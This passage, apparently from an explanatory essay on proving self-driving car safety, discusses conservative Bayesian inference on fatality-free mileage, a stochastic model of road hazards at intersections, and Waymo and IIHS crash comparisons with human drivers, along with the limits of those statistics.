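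The increase is so large because a death changes which prior is worst. After a clean record, the worst case is a good car that only just meets the goal. After a death, the worst case is a good car that is almost perfect, because such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not one of the good ones. The method also needs a lowest possible fatality rate, since even perfect software cannot prevent every tyre failure. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death in a million billion miles. If an assessor could justify a less extreme minimum, such as one death in 100 billion miles, the 3.88 billion miles of driving would fall to about 1.65 billion.

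A death may also make the earlier mileage out of date. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, points out that a fatal crash may force the developer to redesign the car.

The calculation assumes a constant fatality rate, so new software or a new city reopens the question. Suppose that the original version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough for 95% confidence. The extra mileage depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

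| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The same figures apply if the software stays the same and the car moves to another city. The 170 million miles needed for the new version is more than the 69 million the original needed from the start, because the assessor had 90% confidence that the original met its goal but only 80% confidence that the new version is no worse. If engineers repeat the proof for the new version and recheck its assumptions, the assessor can set a θ for it directly and may need only 69 million miles. Generating proofs automatically after each change, as some researchers propose, could therefore save a lot of driving.

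Developers might instead point to a falling rate of disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from the automated system. Zhao and colleagues warn against using this trend to judge safety. Safety drivers sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong, and sometimes miss a danger that, by luck, causes no harm. They may also pay less attention as the system improves, so the rate can fall even if the danger does not. A long downward trend also doesn't guarantee that the latest update is an improvement.

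### How road hazards become accidents

An assessor can also build an estimate from the parts of the car. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car that moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is driving faster than 15 m/s, and whether it is braking for a hazard. The team used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states. In the model, an accident can happen only during a hazard, if perception overlooks the hazard or the driving policy, which includes the planner and any safety checker, responds badly.

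The team calculated the chance of an accident over 9,100 hours, about a year of non-stop driving, for different failure rates:

| What can fail | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks one hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Perception overlooks one hazard in 10,000 | About 0.01% | About 0.01% |
| The driving policy fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 (presumably per hour of hazard) | 1.2% | Just over 2% |

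When both perception and the driving policy could fail, the result depended largely on how often the policy failed on hazards that perception had detected in time. A verified checker could reduce that failure rate, so the result seems to favour formal verification. However, it is weak evidence that perception matters less than planning, because of how the team modelled perception. In these calculations, the car always detects an overlooked hazard eventually, after an average delay of about one to three seconds, and no accident can happen in the meantime. The model therefore leaves out cases such as a car that never detects a person in dark clothing.

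The model may be more useful for showing where a developer should improve the car. At high speed, perception failures did more harm between intersections than at them, while at low speed the reverse was true. A developer could use such results to decide how much failure to tolerate in each component.

Popov and colleagues suggest that a model like theirs could also supply an initial safety claim for assessors to combine with road tests. They acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably estimate all the necessary numbers, including how often a detected hazard still leads to an accident. The model covers only hazards that call for braking and leaves out accidents that no automated car could avoid. By the time a fleet had enough experience to estimate every number accurately, its accident record would give a more precise estimate of its safety than the model.

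Because any prior may be wrong, developers usually start with a small fleet and expand it if nothing alarming happens. In later work described by Popov and colleagues, Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and consider it unavoidable. They use conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk to the public at each stage.

### What fleet records can settle

Waymo's fleet has grown in this way. It drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million such miles in five areas. Waymo (2026) put the total three months earlier at just over 220 million, so at that pace the fleet would have passed RAND's 275 million in July.

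Passing that distance does not show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. RAND's figure applies to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. Waymo's safety statistics also combine many software versions and cover only surface streets, while RAND's human rate includes freeways.

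The record is much more informative about injuries. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most. The approximate numbers for the 271.3 million miles are:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
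| Anyone is reported injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| A pedestrian is injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| A cyclist is injured | 9 | 65 | 86% |

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar conclusion about the fleet's earlier years. The researchers read reports of crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The study is not fully independent of Waymo, because only the company knows how far its cars drove.

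Results based on fewer crashes are less conclusive. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this came from only two crashes. The cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that reduction could be due to chance. Three crashes involved cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict, although Waymo's newer, larger record shows far fewer cyclist injuries than expected.

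Empty cars make the injury comparison look better than the driving alone would justify. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California still carry no passenger. However, empty cars cannot explain the whole difference. Airbags deploy whether or not the Waymo car is occupied, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell, by 82%. Empty cars explain little of the drop in injured pedestrians.

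Fatal crashes remain uncertain. Teoh and colleagues found none in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have had about 1.1 over that distance. Even a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of a clean record. If ε is a hundredth of this local human rate, conservative Bayesian inference gives very different results for the same 50 million miles:

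| Prior confidence θ | Confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 25% |

At the same rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's full 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's fleet had been in two, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have had about a 6% chance of being in two or fewer.

Some harms would not appear in these statistics however many miles the vehicles drove. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle, so the figures leave out a crash between two other cars swerving around a stopped robotaxi. They also leave out delays to ambulances and illegal manoeuvres that don't cause a collision.

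The comparison also uses average drivers, whereas many regulators ask for the standard of a careful and competent driver. Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than humans does not make a fleet "safe". In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

None of the statistics isolates the effect of a proof, but they suggest that one could help most with fatal crashes, for which road evidence takes longer to collect. Waymo's fleet now drives about 17 million miles a month. If every car received new software and no serious-injury crash occurred, Waymo could show in less than a month, with 95% confidence, that the new version seriously injures people no more often than human drivers do. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take about 136 million miles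 without one, or eight months, and Waymo may well have changed the software again by then. A prior confidence of 0.9 in the strictest goal would reduce the eight months to two, but only if the evidence for the proof, its assumptions and its coverage justified that confidence.
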